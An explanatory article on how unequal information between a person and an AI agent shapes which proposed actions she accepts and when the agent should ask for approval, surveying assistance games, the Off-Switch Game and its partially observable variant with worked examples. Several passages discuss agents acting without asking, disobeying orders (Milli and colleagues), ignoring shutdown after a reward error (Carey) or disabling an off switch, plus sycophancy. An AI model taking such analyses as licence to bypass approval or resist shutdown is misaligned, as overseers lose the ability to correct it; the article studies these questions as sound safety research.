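# How asymmetric information between a person and an AI agent changes which proposed actions the person accepts

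## Why would a person reject an action that the agent has good reason to propose?

An AI agent is software that takes actions for somebody, such as booking flights, moving meetings, editing files and sending messages. Before a step that costs money or is hard to undo, it often stops to let a person decide whether to go ahead. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* described one such stop in November 2026. A travel writer had asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. After 21 minutes, the agent had found a $767 fare. It filled in the traveller's details and then asked whether to complete the purchase.

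When a person rejects an action that an agent proposes, the reason is often a simple mistake by the agent, such as picking the wrong airport or misreading a date. But a person can also reject an action when both have reasoned correctly from different information, and they may even be pursuing the same outcome. Economists have studied this situation for decades, mostly with people in both roles, and since 2016 AI researchers have built models of it with a machine in one role.

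### The terms

The *principal* is the person the agent works for, who can accept or reject the actions it proposes. The term comes from law and economics, and AI developers also use it. Anthropic, for example, uses "principals" for everyone its model Claude serves, which includes Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model and the end users. In the simplest case, the user is the only principal.

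A *proposal* is a specific action, such as buying one seat on one flight at one price. *Asking* means submitting the proposal for the person's yes or no instead of acting at once. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live booking by an AI agent in which the customer approved a particular flight and fare, and Mastercard's system tied the payment to that approval, so a payment with other details would have failed. A *rejection* is the person's refusal of the proposal, including overriding it with another action.

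*Private information* is whatever the person or the agent knows and the other does not. Software "knows" a fact here only in the sense that its estimates take the fact into account. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of a used-car sale. The seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not, so a buyer who cannot trust the seller may walk away from a good car. In that sale, the buyer lacks a fact and the seller would profit from misstating it. Hammond and colleagues point out that unequal information can prevent cooperation even when the parties share an objective and nobody would profit from lying.

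To isolate the effect of the missing fact, theorists assume a *common payoff*, meaning that the same outcome rewards both sides equally and they differ only in what they know. The assumption is much older than AI agents. Radner (2018), in an entry for the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, observes that people in an organisation typically differ in their actions, information and goals, and that team theory drops the difference in goals to keep the mathematics tractable. The common payoff is therefore a simplification, and how well it fits an AI agent depends on how its developers built and trained it.

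### When the principal accepts

An idealised principal compares the proposal with whatever would happen otherwise. She accepts action *a* over the alternative *b* when

E[U(a) | what she knows] > E[U(b) | what she knows]

where U is the payoff and E its expected value, the average over the possibilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent makes the same comparison on the basis of what it knows. Under a common payoff U is the same function for both, so any difference between their answers has to come from the part after the bar.

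Take an invented example. An agent has to get its principal to a conference in another city, and it proposes a flight at six in the morning. Her calendar and her past trips suggest that she wants to hear the opening session. She may, however, want to spend that morning at home. On a scale where booking nothing is worth 0, the agent's figures are these:

| What the principal wants | Probability the agent gives it | Value of the early flight |
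|---|---|---|
| To hear the opening session | 0.8 | +40 |
| To spend the morning at home | 0.2 | −100 |

The expected value is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−100) = 32 − 20 = +12. This is above 0, so the agent has good reason to propose the flight, as it would whenever the probability of the opening session is above 100/140, or about 0.71.

The principal doesn't need the average because she knows which row she is in. She accepts the flight if she wants the opening session, since it is then worth +40 to her, and rejects it if she wants the morning at home, since it is then worth −100. Neither side has made a mistake in either case. The agent's +12 is the correct average given its evidence, although any one principal receives either +40 or −100 from the flight.

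If the agent's probabilities are accurate, its principal will refuse one in five proposals of this kind. The agent can't work out which ones by thinking harder about the same calendar. It could avoid refusals by never proposing the flight, but it would then lose the +40 in the other four cases. Zero rejections is therefore a poor goal for an agent that lacks information its principal has, even without counting the value to her of being able to refuse.

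The alternative *b* matters as much as the proposal, and an agent can easily get it wrong. After the Gemini agent found a $767 flight, the writer for Afar gave the same requirements to Google's AI Mode, a conversational search tool, which found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. A traveller who already knew of the cheaper fare would have had good reason to refuse the first one, even if it was better than not travelling. In the invented case, suppose the principal does want the opening session, but a colleague has offered her a lift that is worth +55 to her. She turns down a flight worth +40, but an agent that compares the flight only with staying at home would wrongly predict that she accepts it.

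The rule describes how a principal would answer with enough time and attention to work it out, but real principals may have neither. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated approval requests burden users, and that handing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

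### Three sources of disagreement

The early flight is a case of a *hidden goal*, which is private information, usually held by the principal, about what outcome is wanted. She may never have mentioned the morning at home simply because nobody asked, rather than to conceal it.

A *hidden state* is private information about the world, and either side can hold it. Suppose the agent knows for certain that the principal wants to attend the opening session, and it proposes a six o'clock flight. She rejects it because she knows of an eight o'clock flight that would also get her there in time, which she values at +50 because she could sleep longer. But the agent has read a notice that the airline has cancelled the eight o'clock flight. She would have accepted the proposal if she had seen the notice. In the reverse case, the organisers have phoned her to say that the opening session will now start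 after lunch, and the agent is working from the old programme.

When a person rejects a proposal because the agent is missing a fact about the situation, the rejection can look just like one caused by a preference the agent doesn't know about. A reporter for The Business Times' *Last to board* asked Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company Ixigo, to arrange a trip to the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. The reporter wanted to attend the first two days, stay close to the venue, and keep the total within 50,000 rupees. Tara first proposed flights a week too early. The request stated the goal in detail, but Tara didn't have the festival's dates. Rajnish Kumar, Ixigo's co-founder, explained that the company restricts the assistant to certain sources and that it should have found the dates. An agent that interpreted the reporter's refusal as a dislike of morning departures, or of the airline,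 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) calculates the value of a proposal by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its worth to the person, then adding the results. In this model, the person knows the goal, which determines how much each outcome is worth, while the AI knows the state, which determines how likely each outcome is, so neither can calculate the proposal's value alone.

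The remaining source of disagreement is a real difference in what the person and the agent want. Suppose the developer earns a commission on the 6 a.m. flight and has built the agent to count that commission as a gain, but the principal wants her morning at home. Even if she tells the agent this and the agent tells her about the commission, they will still rank the flight differently. Such a difference can also arise when the agent is not self-interested. An agent that serves several principals, in Anthropic's sense of the word, may faithfully follow a business that wants the lowest fare while the employee who has to travel wants to sleep.

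One way to tell the sources of disagreement apart is to consider what would happen if the person and the agent both knew everything. Disagreements that come from a hidden goal or a hidden state would disappear, but a real difference in what they want would remain. Sharing all the available evidence is not the same as knowing everything, however. Two parties with different *priors*, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence, can read the same fog forecast and still put different odds on the airport opening by six. This is presumably why Radner's definition of a team requires common beliefs as well as common interests. Most of the game-theoretic models also include this requirement, in the form of a common prior.

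The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Mirsky and colleagues pair uncertainty about a fact with inquiry, competing proposals with deliberation, and conflicting interests with negotiation. They add that people can disagree without anyone having made an error, since they may legitimately rank values differently. An agent wastes a principal's time if it starts bargaining when she just hasn't seen the cancellation notice, and will soon annoy her if it keeps sending information when she wants a different outcome.

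### How this differs from the principal–agent problem in economics

The terms "principal" and "agent" are probably most familiar from the economics of the firm. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people, the principals, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service for them and delegate some decisions to that person. Jensen and Meckling argue that if both parties maximise their own utility, there is good reason to think the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. For example, a manager who owns only part of a company bears only part of the cost of a lavish office, and so may spend more on it than the other owners would want.

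Jensen and Meckling identify three costs of this arrangement. The principal spends money on monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits and pay schemes. The agent spends money on bonding, meaning guarantees of good conduct. The third cost, residual loss, is the welfare the principal still loses through the agent's choices.

Paying the agent a bonus for good bookings or auditing its motives would not help with the early flight. The agent already counts the principal's +40 and −100 as its own, so either measure would leave its estimate at +12. To change that estimate, the agent needs one fact about her morning.

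Ui notes that more information always helps parties with a common goal but can leave parties with different goals worse off. A principal who shares a payoff with her agent can tell it everything at no risk. She may do better to withhold her highest acceptable fare from an agent with interests of its own.

It is debatable how well a common payoff describes real AI systems. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) contrast AI with economics, where human agents have desires of their own. In AI, they write, the misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. That is convincing for a robot whose designers write its reward function. But developers of language-model agents shape behaviour through training, which can produce tendencies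 that nobody wrote down. Mirsky and colleagues mention sycophancy, in which a system agrees with the user instead of offering useful correction. If such a tendency drives the proposals, telling the agent more about the principal's goal may not be enough to fix the misalignment.

### Where the assistance game comes from

The formal model behind much of this work comes from that 2016 paper. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring from a person's behaviour which reward they are maximising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method to give machines the right goals. First, a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would seek coffee for itself after watching people drink it in the morning. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if unobserved, which rules out the person teaching the robot.

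Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, determines what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only the prior distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore works for the human's actual reward from the first move, without knowing what that reward is. Researchers now use the name *assistance game* for common-payoff games of this kind, in which the agent must learn the principal's preferences as it goes.

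In a small example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so on her own the human would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A person who understands how the agent learns will therefore choose partly based on what the agent will learn from her choice.

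Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that once the robot acts alone and can learn nothing more, it should maximise reward for the mean of its belief about θ. An agent in that position would buy the six o'clock ticket because it scores +12, and one principal in five would be left with a ticket they did not want.

Such games can be hard even when the human and the assistant share a payoff. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated version in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only the human's actions. They give algorithms that guarantee, over many rounds, about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the best joint policy's payoff, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

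The 2016 game also has no step at which the human approves or refuses a particular action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to agents built on language models, in a version much closer to the booking assistant. The user's intent is hidden from the agent, and both share a reward that falls whenever the user reads a question, writes an answer or receives the wrong action. After the opening request, the agent can ask a question or act on its best guess. In one variant, the user can correct an action, or accept it and end the conversation.

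## When should an agent ask a person who knows the goal better?

In the early-flight example, the principal knows how she wants to spend her morning, and the agent can only assign probabilities to what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this situation with a game short enough to solve by hand. The paper is about whether a robot would leave its own off switch working, but the moves are the same for an agent that can either submit a purchase for approval or simply make it.

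### The Off-Switch Game

The agent has one action available, which is worth U to the principal. She knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, and both sides receive U.
- It can stop, and both receive 0.
- It can ask, which means announcing the action and waiting. If she lets it go ahead, both receive U. If she refuses, both receive 0.

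A rational principal approves when U is at least 0 and refuses otherwise. Asking her therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). The agent doesn't know U in advance, so it values asking at the average, E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the best it can do is act if the average value of the action is positive and stop if it is negative, which yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is the difference:

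gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain can never be negative. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is positive whenever the agent assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

For the early flight, the sums are:

| Agent's choice | She wants the opening session (0.8) | She wants the morning at home (0.2) | Expected value |
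|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +40 | −100 | +12 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +40 | 0 | +32 |

The gain from asking is 32 − 12 = 20, all of it from the one case in five in which her refusal prevents a loss of 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the argument holds even for a highly confident agent. If the probability of the opening session were 0.99, acting would be worth 38.6 and asking 39.6, a gain of only 1.

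The agent gains from asking only if her answer depends on U. If she approved four in five proposals at random, asking would be worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. Booking the flight without asking would be worth 12, so the agent would do better to book it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps. The original game is the one-step case. The agent in the 2025 paper uses rewards to learn when to ask, instead of working it out from its uncertainty about what the person wants.

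### A principal who makes mistakes

People sometimes approve things they will regret and refuse things they would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

Suppose the principal gives the wrong answer about the flight with probability e, whichever morning she wants. Asking is then worth 32 × (1 − e) − 20 × e, or 32 − 52e. This is more than the +12 from acting as long as e is below about 0.38, so the agent should ask even a fairly careless principal.

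The paper itself uses a model in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. The principal approves with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. With β at 100 in the flight example, she would refuse a flight she wants 40 percent of the time and approve one she doesn't want 27 percent of the time. Asking her would still be worth about +13.8. For an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking works out as

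gain = σ² × (average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the agent's best guess)

Asking is most useful when the agent is unsure what the person wants and her answers reliably reflect it. It is less useful when the agent's evidence already strongly favors one option. Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that discounts good evidence is less useful to the person.

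Even a small chance that the person answers wrongly can make asking worse than acting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel worth between −10 and +90 to its principal, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the agent does better to book without asking. The flight allows far more error because she could lose up to 100 from an unwanted flight, but at most 10 from an unwanted hotel booking.

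Neth also distinguishes asking for information from asking for approval. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But the theorem applies to someone who remains free to choose after hearing the information, and an agent that asks for approval has to do as the principal says. If her answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, there is about a 16 percent chance that she wants a hotel she has refused. A hotel she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want costs her only 5, so booking still has a positive expected value after a refusal. An agent that could ignore her answer would book either way and get 40 on average, while one bound by her answer would get about 39.7.

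If the agent's probabilities are right, principals do slightly better on average when it doesn't ask. Neth worries that nobody can be sure the probabilities are right. The Off-Switch Game was attractive because an uncertain agent would always defer, so designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly. But when principals make mistakes, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

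*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies mistakes over many rounds. In each round, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot can follow it or do something else. An obedient robot follows every order. A robot that infers preferences uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an action, then takes the action that is best by that estimate.

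A robot that acts on the average of a correct posterior over the person's preferences provably never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys every order. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational, because every order she gives is then already the best one. If she makes mistakes, the robot that infers her preferences eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. The more erratic she is, the more this robot can improve on obedience in the long run, but it takes longer to learn because each order is weaker evidence.

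This advantage comes entirely from disobeying, which is uncomfortable for anyone designing a booking assistant. The robot in the model cannot question an odd order, but a booking assistant could ask the principal whether she really meant the flight with two stops, often with only one extra message.

### An agent with the wrong model of the principal

The proofs in favour of inferring preferences assume that the agent's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues simulate agents with incorrect models, in a setting where the person's preferences depend on ten features of each action. An agent whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys. If the model instead lacks features that matter to the person, the agent obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys.

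An agent might model flights only by fare, airline and arrival time, when the person also cares about being at home. Those features would not explain why the person refuses some flights, so the agent would tend to treat the refusals as errors.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. If its model is adequate, it nearly always should have. If too few actions match the orders, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this did better than plain inference when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

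*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an occasional error in the agent's reward function leaves the person better off without the agent. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. The person knows which value the risky action has. Nine agents in ten have the right reward function. In the tenth, a sign error turns the −50 into +54, so the agent takes the risky action no matter what she tells it. A faulty agent therefore takes an action worth −50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5, while the other cases can raise it by less than 2.

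Giving the person a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to follow it, because the faulty agent calculates that shutting down would lose a large gain. Carey then makes the agent shut down automatically when told to. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. This protection fails if the agent can find a route that avoids the point where the person could stop it.

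Carey's sign error is an invented case, but a wrong prior can do the same damage. The agent uses the same estimate to choose an action and to decide whether to ask, so an error in the estimate can remove the check when it is needed. For a purchase or a deletion, putting the approval step in separate software is safer, as Mastercard did for the live flight booking.

### What asking costs

In the Off-Switch Game, the person answers instantly and without effort. Freedman and Gleave relax this assumption in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), where the person has to spend time and effort on each proposal and the agent has to wait. ("Corrigibility" means accepting correction.) They imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

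If each request has a cost c, the agent should ask only when the gain from asking is larger than c. It should ask about the early flight if asking costs less than 20. If it were 99 percent sure about the opening session, asking would not be worth a cost above 1.

Freedman and Gleave argue that people judge short, simple actions more reliably than long plans, so an agent could reduce the person's mistakes by splitting a plan into small steps and asking about each one. But longer tasks then require more requests. An agent planning a trip could ask for one approval of the whole itinerary or a dozen approvals of its parts, and neither is always better.

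Freedman and Gleave also point out that a bare refusal is ambiguous when there is more than one round. Suppose the first action an agent proposes is worth −1, another is worth +1, and there are a hundred rounds. If the principal can refuse only by telling the agent to shut down, the agent has a reason to stay on and propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave solve this by adding a third answer, "wait", which turns down the action without ending the task. With that answer available, the agent has no reason to stay on when the principal tells it to shut down.

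An agent can also ask a question before it has anything specific to propose. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to such questions. A language model lists possible goals with their probabilities, simulates answers to a question, and estimates how much those answers would improve its final choice. It asks the question whose benefit most exceeds the burden of asking, and acts when no question's benefit exceeds that burden. In one test, the agent sees five of a user's earlier flight choices and has to predict which of three new flights the user will prefer.

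The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty for asking was high. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for the diagnoses than for the animals.

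The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for multi-step tasks and supplied it at different points. On one set of tasks, agents with a clearly stated goal succeeded at least once in three tries in 80 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for agents without it. When the goal was supplied a tenth of the way through, the success rate was 78 percent. When it was supplied three tenths of the way through, the rate was 50 percent, and by seven tenths supplying it no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway, because agents could partly work them out by exploring.

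In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a session and Claude halfway through, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal.

More recent agents still tend to guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave incomplete queries to three agents that search the web and write long reports, one of them built on GPT-5.4. The agents often failed to notice that information was missing. Even when they did, they often went ahead without asking, and their searches relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the user's words. The reports' citations were about as accurate as with complete queries, but the reports met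 the users' needs less well.

The study also gives a reason not to expect complete instructions. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers rewrote a query after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information missing from the first. A person may know her goal better than the agent does but not think to mention part of it until she sees a result that leaves that part out.

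### When several agents share one person

So far the penalty for asking has been a fixed number. When one person oversees several agents, each question also delays the answers to the other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has a task that requires a fact it doesn't have, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the fact or work on parts of the task that don't need it. It can also ask the person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. After asking, it can keep searching or working, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

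The model doesn't let agents act on a guess, which is the central temptation in the Off-Switch Game. It also assumes that every answer is correct. An agent only has to decide whether to look for the fact or ask for it.

If an agent has nothing else to do, its best policy is to search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. In one example from the paper, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the person is at most 1.5, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three if it is 8.

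Their most surprising theorem concerns an agent that does have other work to do. It might seem that such an agent can afford to put off asking. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, having other work makes it best to ask sooner. In their illustration, each period of delay costs 1, as does interrupting the person and as does each answer. A search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and there is an even chance that the records contain the fact, in which case one search finds it. The expected total costs are:

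| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

For example, the agent that has no other work and searches first loses 1.1 to the period and the search. Half the time the search fails, and the agent then loses another 1 to the interruption, 1 to the answer and an average of 2 to the wait. Its average loss is therefore 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1.

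When the agent has other work to do, searching for an answer delays that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent works. An agent that still has to calculate each supplier's total cost should therefore ask the manager about delivery times straight away, and one that has finished should check the old orders first. Asking earlier raises from 0.5 to 0.75 the chance that the manager has to answer, yet it is the better policy even after counting her time. An agent that asks fewer questions is therefore not necessarily using her attention well.

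Which agent's question a person should answer first depends on the other tasks in the queue. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, she should answer A first. But if a task C that only she can resolve is also waiting, she should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because otherwise B and C would probably both have to wait. A priority score calculated from each task alone therefore can't give the right order in both cases.

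Wang and colleagues therefore propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the optimum, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, the policy cost 11 percent less on average than one that ignored the queue, although the saving varied widely between runs. It saved nothing when searches were just as expensive but the person was always available.

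## What changes when each side knows something the other does not?

In the Off-Switch Game, the principal knows everything the agent knows, so the agent loses nothing by leaving the decision to her. That changes if the agent has read the airline's cancellation notice and she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the moves of the original game but lets each side see only part of the situation. It finds that an agent can then serve a perfectly rational principal better by sometimes acting without asking her.

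### The game

The game has one possible action and lasts one round. It starts with a random state of the world, which covers everything that affects the payoff, including what the principal wants. The principal and the agent each receive a private observation, which may reveal part of the state. The agent then acts, stops or asks, as before. Both receive the same payoff, which depends only on the state and on whether the action went ahead, so asking itself still carries no penalty. Both know the rules, including the probability of each state and what kinds of things the other can observe. In the basic version, they can't tell each other what they saw.

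A *policy* assigns a move to every observation a player might receive. An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for the agent and one for the principal that together give the highest expected payoff. It is the plan the two would choose if they could meet before either had seen anything. Randomising never improves on the best plan that fixes one move for each observation, so it is enough to compare plans of that kind.

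### The File Deletion Game

The paper's main example has a principal who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

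| Principal's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 machine, which accounts for the −5. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always asks. A principal on version 1.0 can't tell whether the request is about code worth +3 or code worth −5. The average is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is +2, so she approves. Now suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, while she answers as before. The four equally likely cases compare like this:

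| Case | Always ask | Ask only about modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | She refuses: 0 | The agent runs it: +3 |
| 1.0, modern | She refuses: 0 | She refuses: 0 |
| 2.0, legacy | She approves: −1 | The agent runs it: −1 |
| 2.0, modern | She approves: +5 | She approves: +5 |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 |

The whole difference comes from legacy code on version 1.0, where she refuses code that would have worked. An extra 3 in one case out of four raises the average by 3/4.

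Her answers about legacy code are wrong on both machines. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it works, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking her about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5 on average, which is worse than leaving the files alone, while running it without asking is worth +1. With modern code, the same two answers are right, so asking is worth +2.5, while running the code without asking would average 0.

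Garber and colleagues count acting without asking as a way of avoiding shutdown, because the principal loses her chance to stop the action. The agent here acts without asking only because her answer, though reasonable given what she knows, would make the result worse on average, not because it has any interest in staying switched on.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

If both had all the facts, the code would run only in the +3 and +5 cases, for an average of 2. They could reach the same average even if just one of them had all the facts. If the principal also saw the code type, the agent could ask her every time and she would always answer correctly. If the agent also saw her version, it could make every decision itself.

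One side's observation is *redundant* if it adds nothing about the state to what the other side's observation already shows. For example, if the principal has read a weather report and the agent has only a garbled summary of it, the agent's observation is redundant, even though the principal may not know the full state or exactly what the agent saw. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the agent always asks in some optimal policy pair when its own observation is redundant, and never asks in some optimal pair when the principal's is redundant.

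The original Off-Switch Game belongs to the first case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that this setting is limited because the principal's answer is the agent's only source of information about the objective. With other sources, they wrote, an agent might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the File Deletion Game, the other source would be harmless. A real agent could probably find the operating-system version with a single command, and then it would not need to ask.

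### Why more knowledge can mean less asking

In the cases in between, the agent does not always ask more when the principal learns more or when the agent itself knows less. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples to both patterns.

In the first, the principal's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Principal's version | Type A code | Type B code |
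|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the principal knows only the first digit of her version, the agent's best policy is to ask about everything. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she knows the full version, she also approves on 1.1, where the average of −2 and +3 is positive. If the agent still asked about everything, the overall average would rise to 7/6. But the agent can now do better by running type A code at once and asking only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3.

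This policy would have been a mistake with the less-informed principal. Running type A without asking gains 1 on version 1.0 but loses 2 on version 1.1, and that principal would have prevented both. The better-informed principal approves everything on version 1.1 to get the +3 from type B, so the loss of 2 happens whether or not the agent asks. The only effect of not asking is then the gain of 1 on version 1.0.

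In the second counterexample, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the agent sees how many bugs there are. Again, all six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely.

| Principal | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

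An agent that can tell all three levels apart should ask when there are few or some bugs and start fixing at once when there are many. When asked, novices approve and experts refuse, so the pair gets every positive payoff and no negative one, for an average of 11/6. An agent that can't distinguish "some" from "many" should ask only when there are few. For an expert, the two levels it confuses are worth −1 and +2, so her refusal would lower the payoff on average. This agent asks less often than the better-informed one, and the average payoff falls to 10/6.

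An agent that has started asking less may therefore be serving its principal better or worse. Fewer requests go with a higher payoff in the first example and a lower one in the second. Garber and colleagues explain that the two observations determine the combinations of states in which the pair can make the action happen. New information can make a better combination possible, and reaching it may take more or less asking.

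Extra information never lowers the payoff of the best policy pair, because the person and the agent can always ignore it. Garber and colleagues take this from a 2010 theorem by the economists Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which depends on how "more information" is defined. Roughly, one arrangement is more informative than another if adding noise separately to each side's observation turns the first into the second.

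The paper's example of why this matters is a game with two coins, in which the action is worth +2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. When each side sees one coin, the best pair of strategies averages 3/4. When the principal learns only whether the coins differ and the agent sees nothing, the average is 1. Neither side then knows what either coin shows, but the principal knows whether the action is worth taking. Likewise, a principal deciding about the file deletion needs to know only whether the code suits her machine.

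### Messages with a limited vocabulary

Garber and colleagues also let each side send one free message before the agent moves. If the agent has a distinct message for everything it might observe, it can always ask. Two messages are enough in the File Deletion Game. An agent that labels every request "legacy" or "modern" gets the full average payoff of 2, while one that runs legacy code without asking gets 7/4. A principal who can report everything she observes can leave every decision to the agent.

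The effects of limited vocabularies are less predictable. In the paper's example, the agent sees X, Y or Z and the principal sees one of four situations. The table rescales the payoffs so that all twelve combinations are equally likely, and raises the paper's payoff for the third situation under Z from +1 to +1.5.

| Principal sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
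| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the agent should always ask. The principal approves only in situation 4, and the payoffs over the twelve combinations add up to 30. With two labels, the best plan is to use one for X and the other for Y and to act on Z without asking, which brings the total to 39.5. If the agent also asked about Z, it would have to reuse the label for X or Y, and the total would be 39. With three labels, always asking is best again, with a total of 41.5. At the printed value of +1, the two plans with two labels tie at 39, so acting on Z without asking is strictly better only after the small change.

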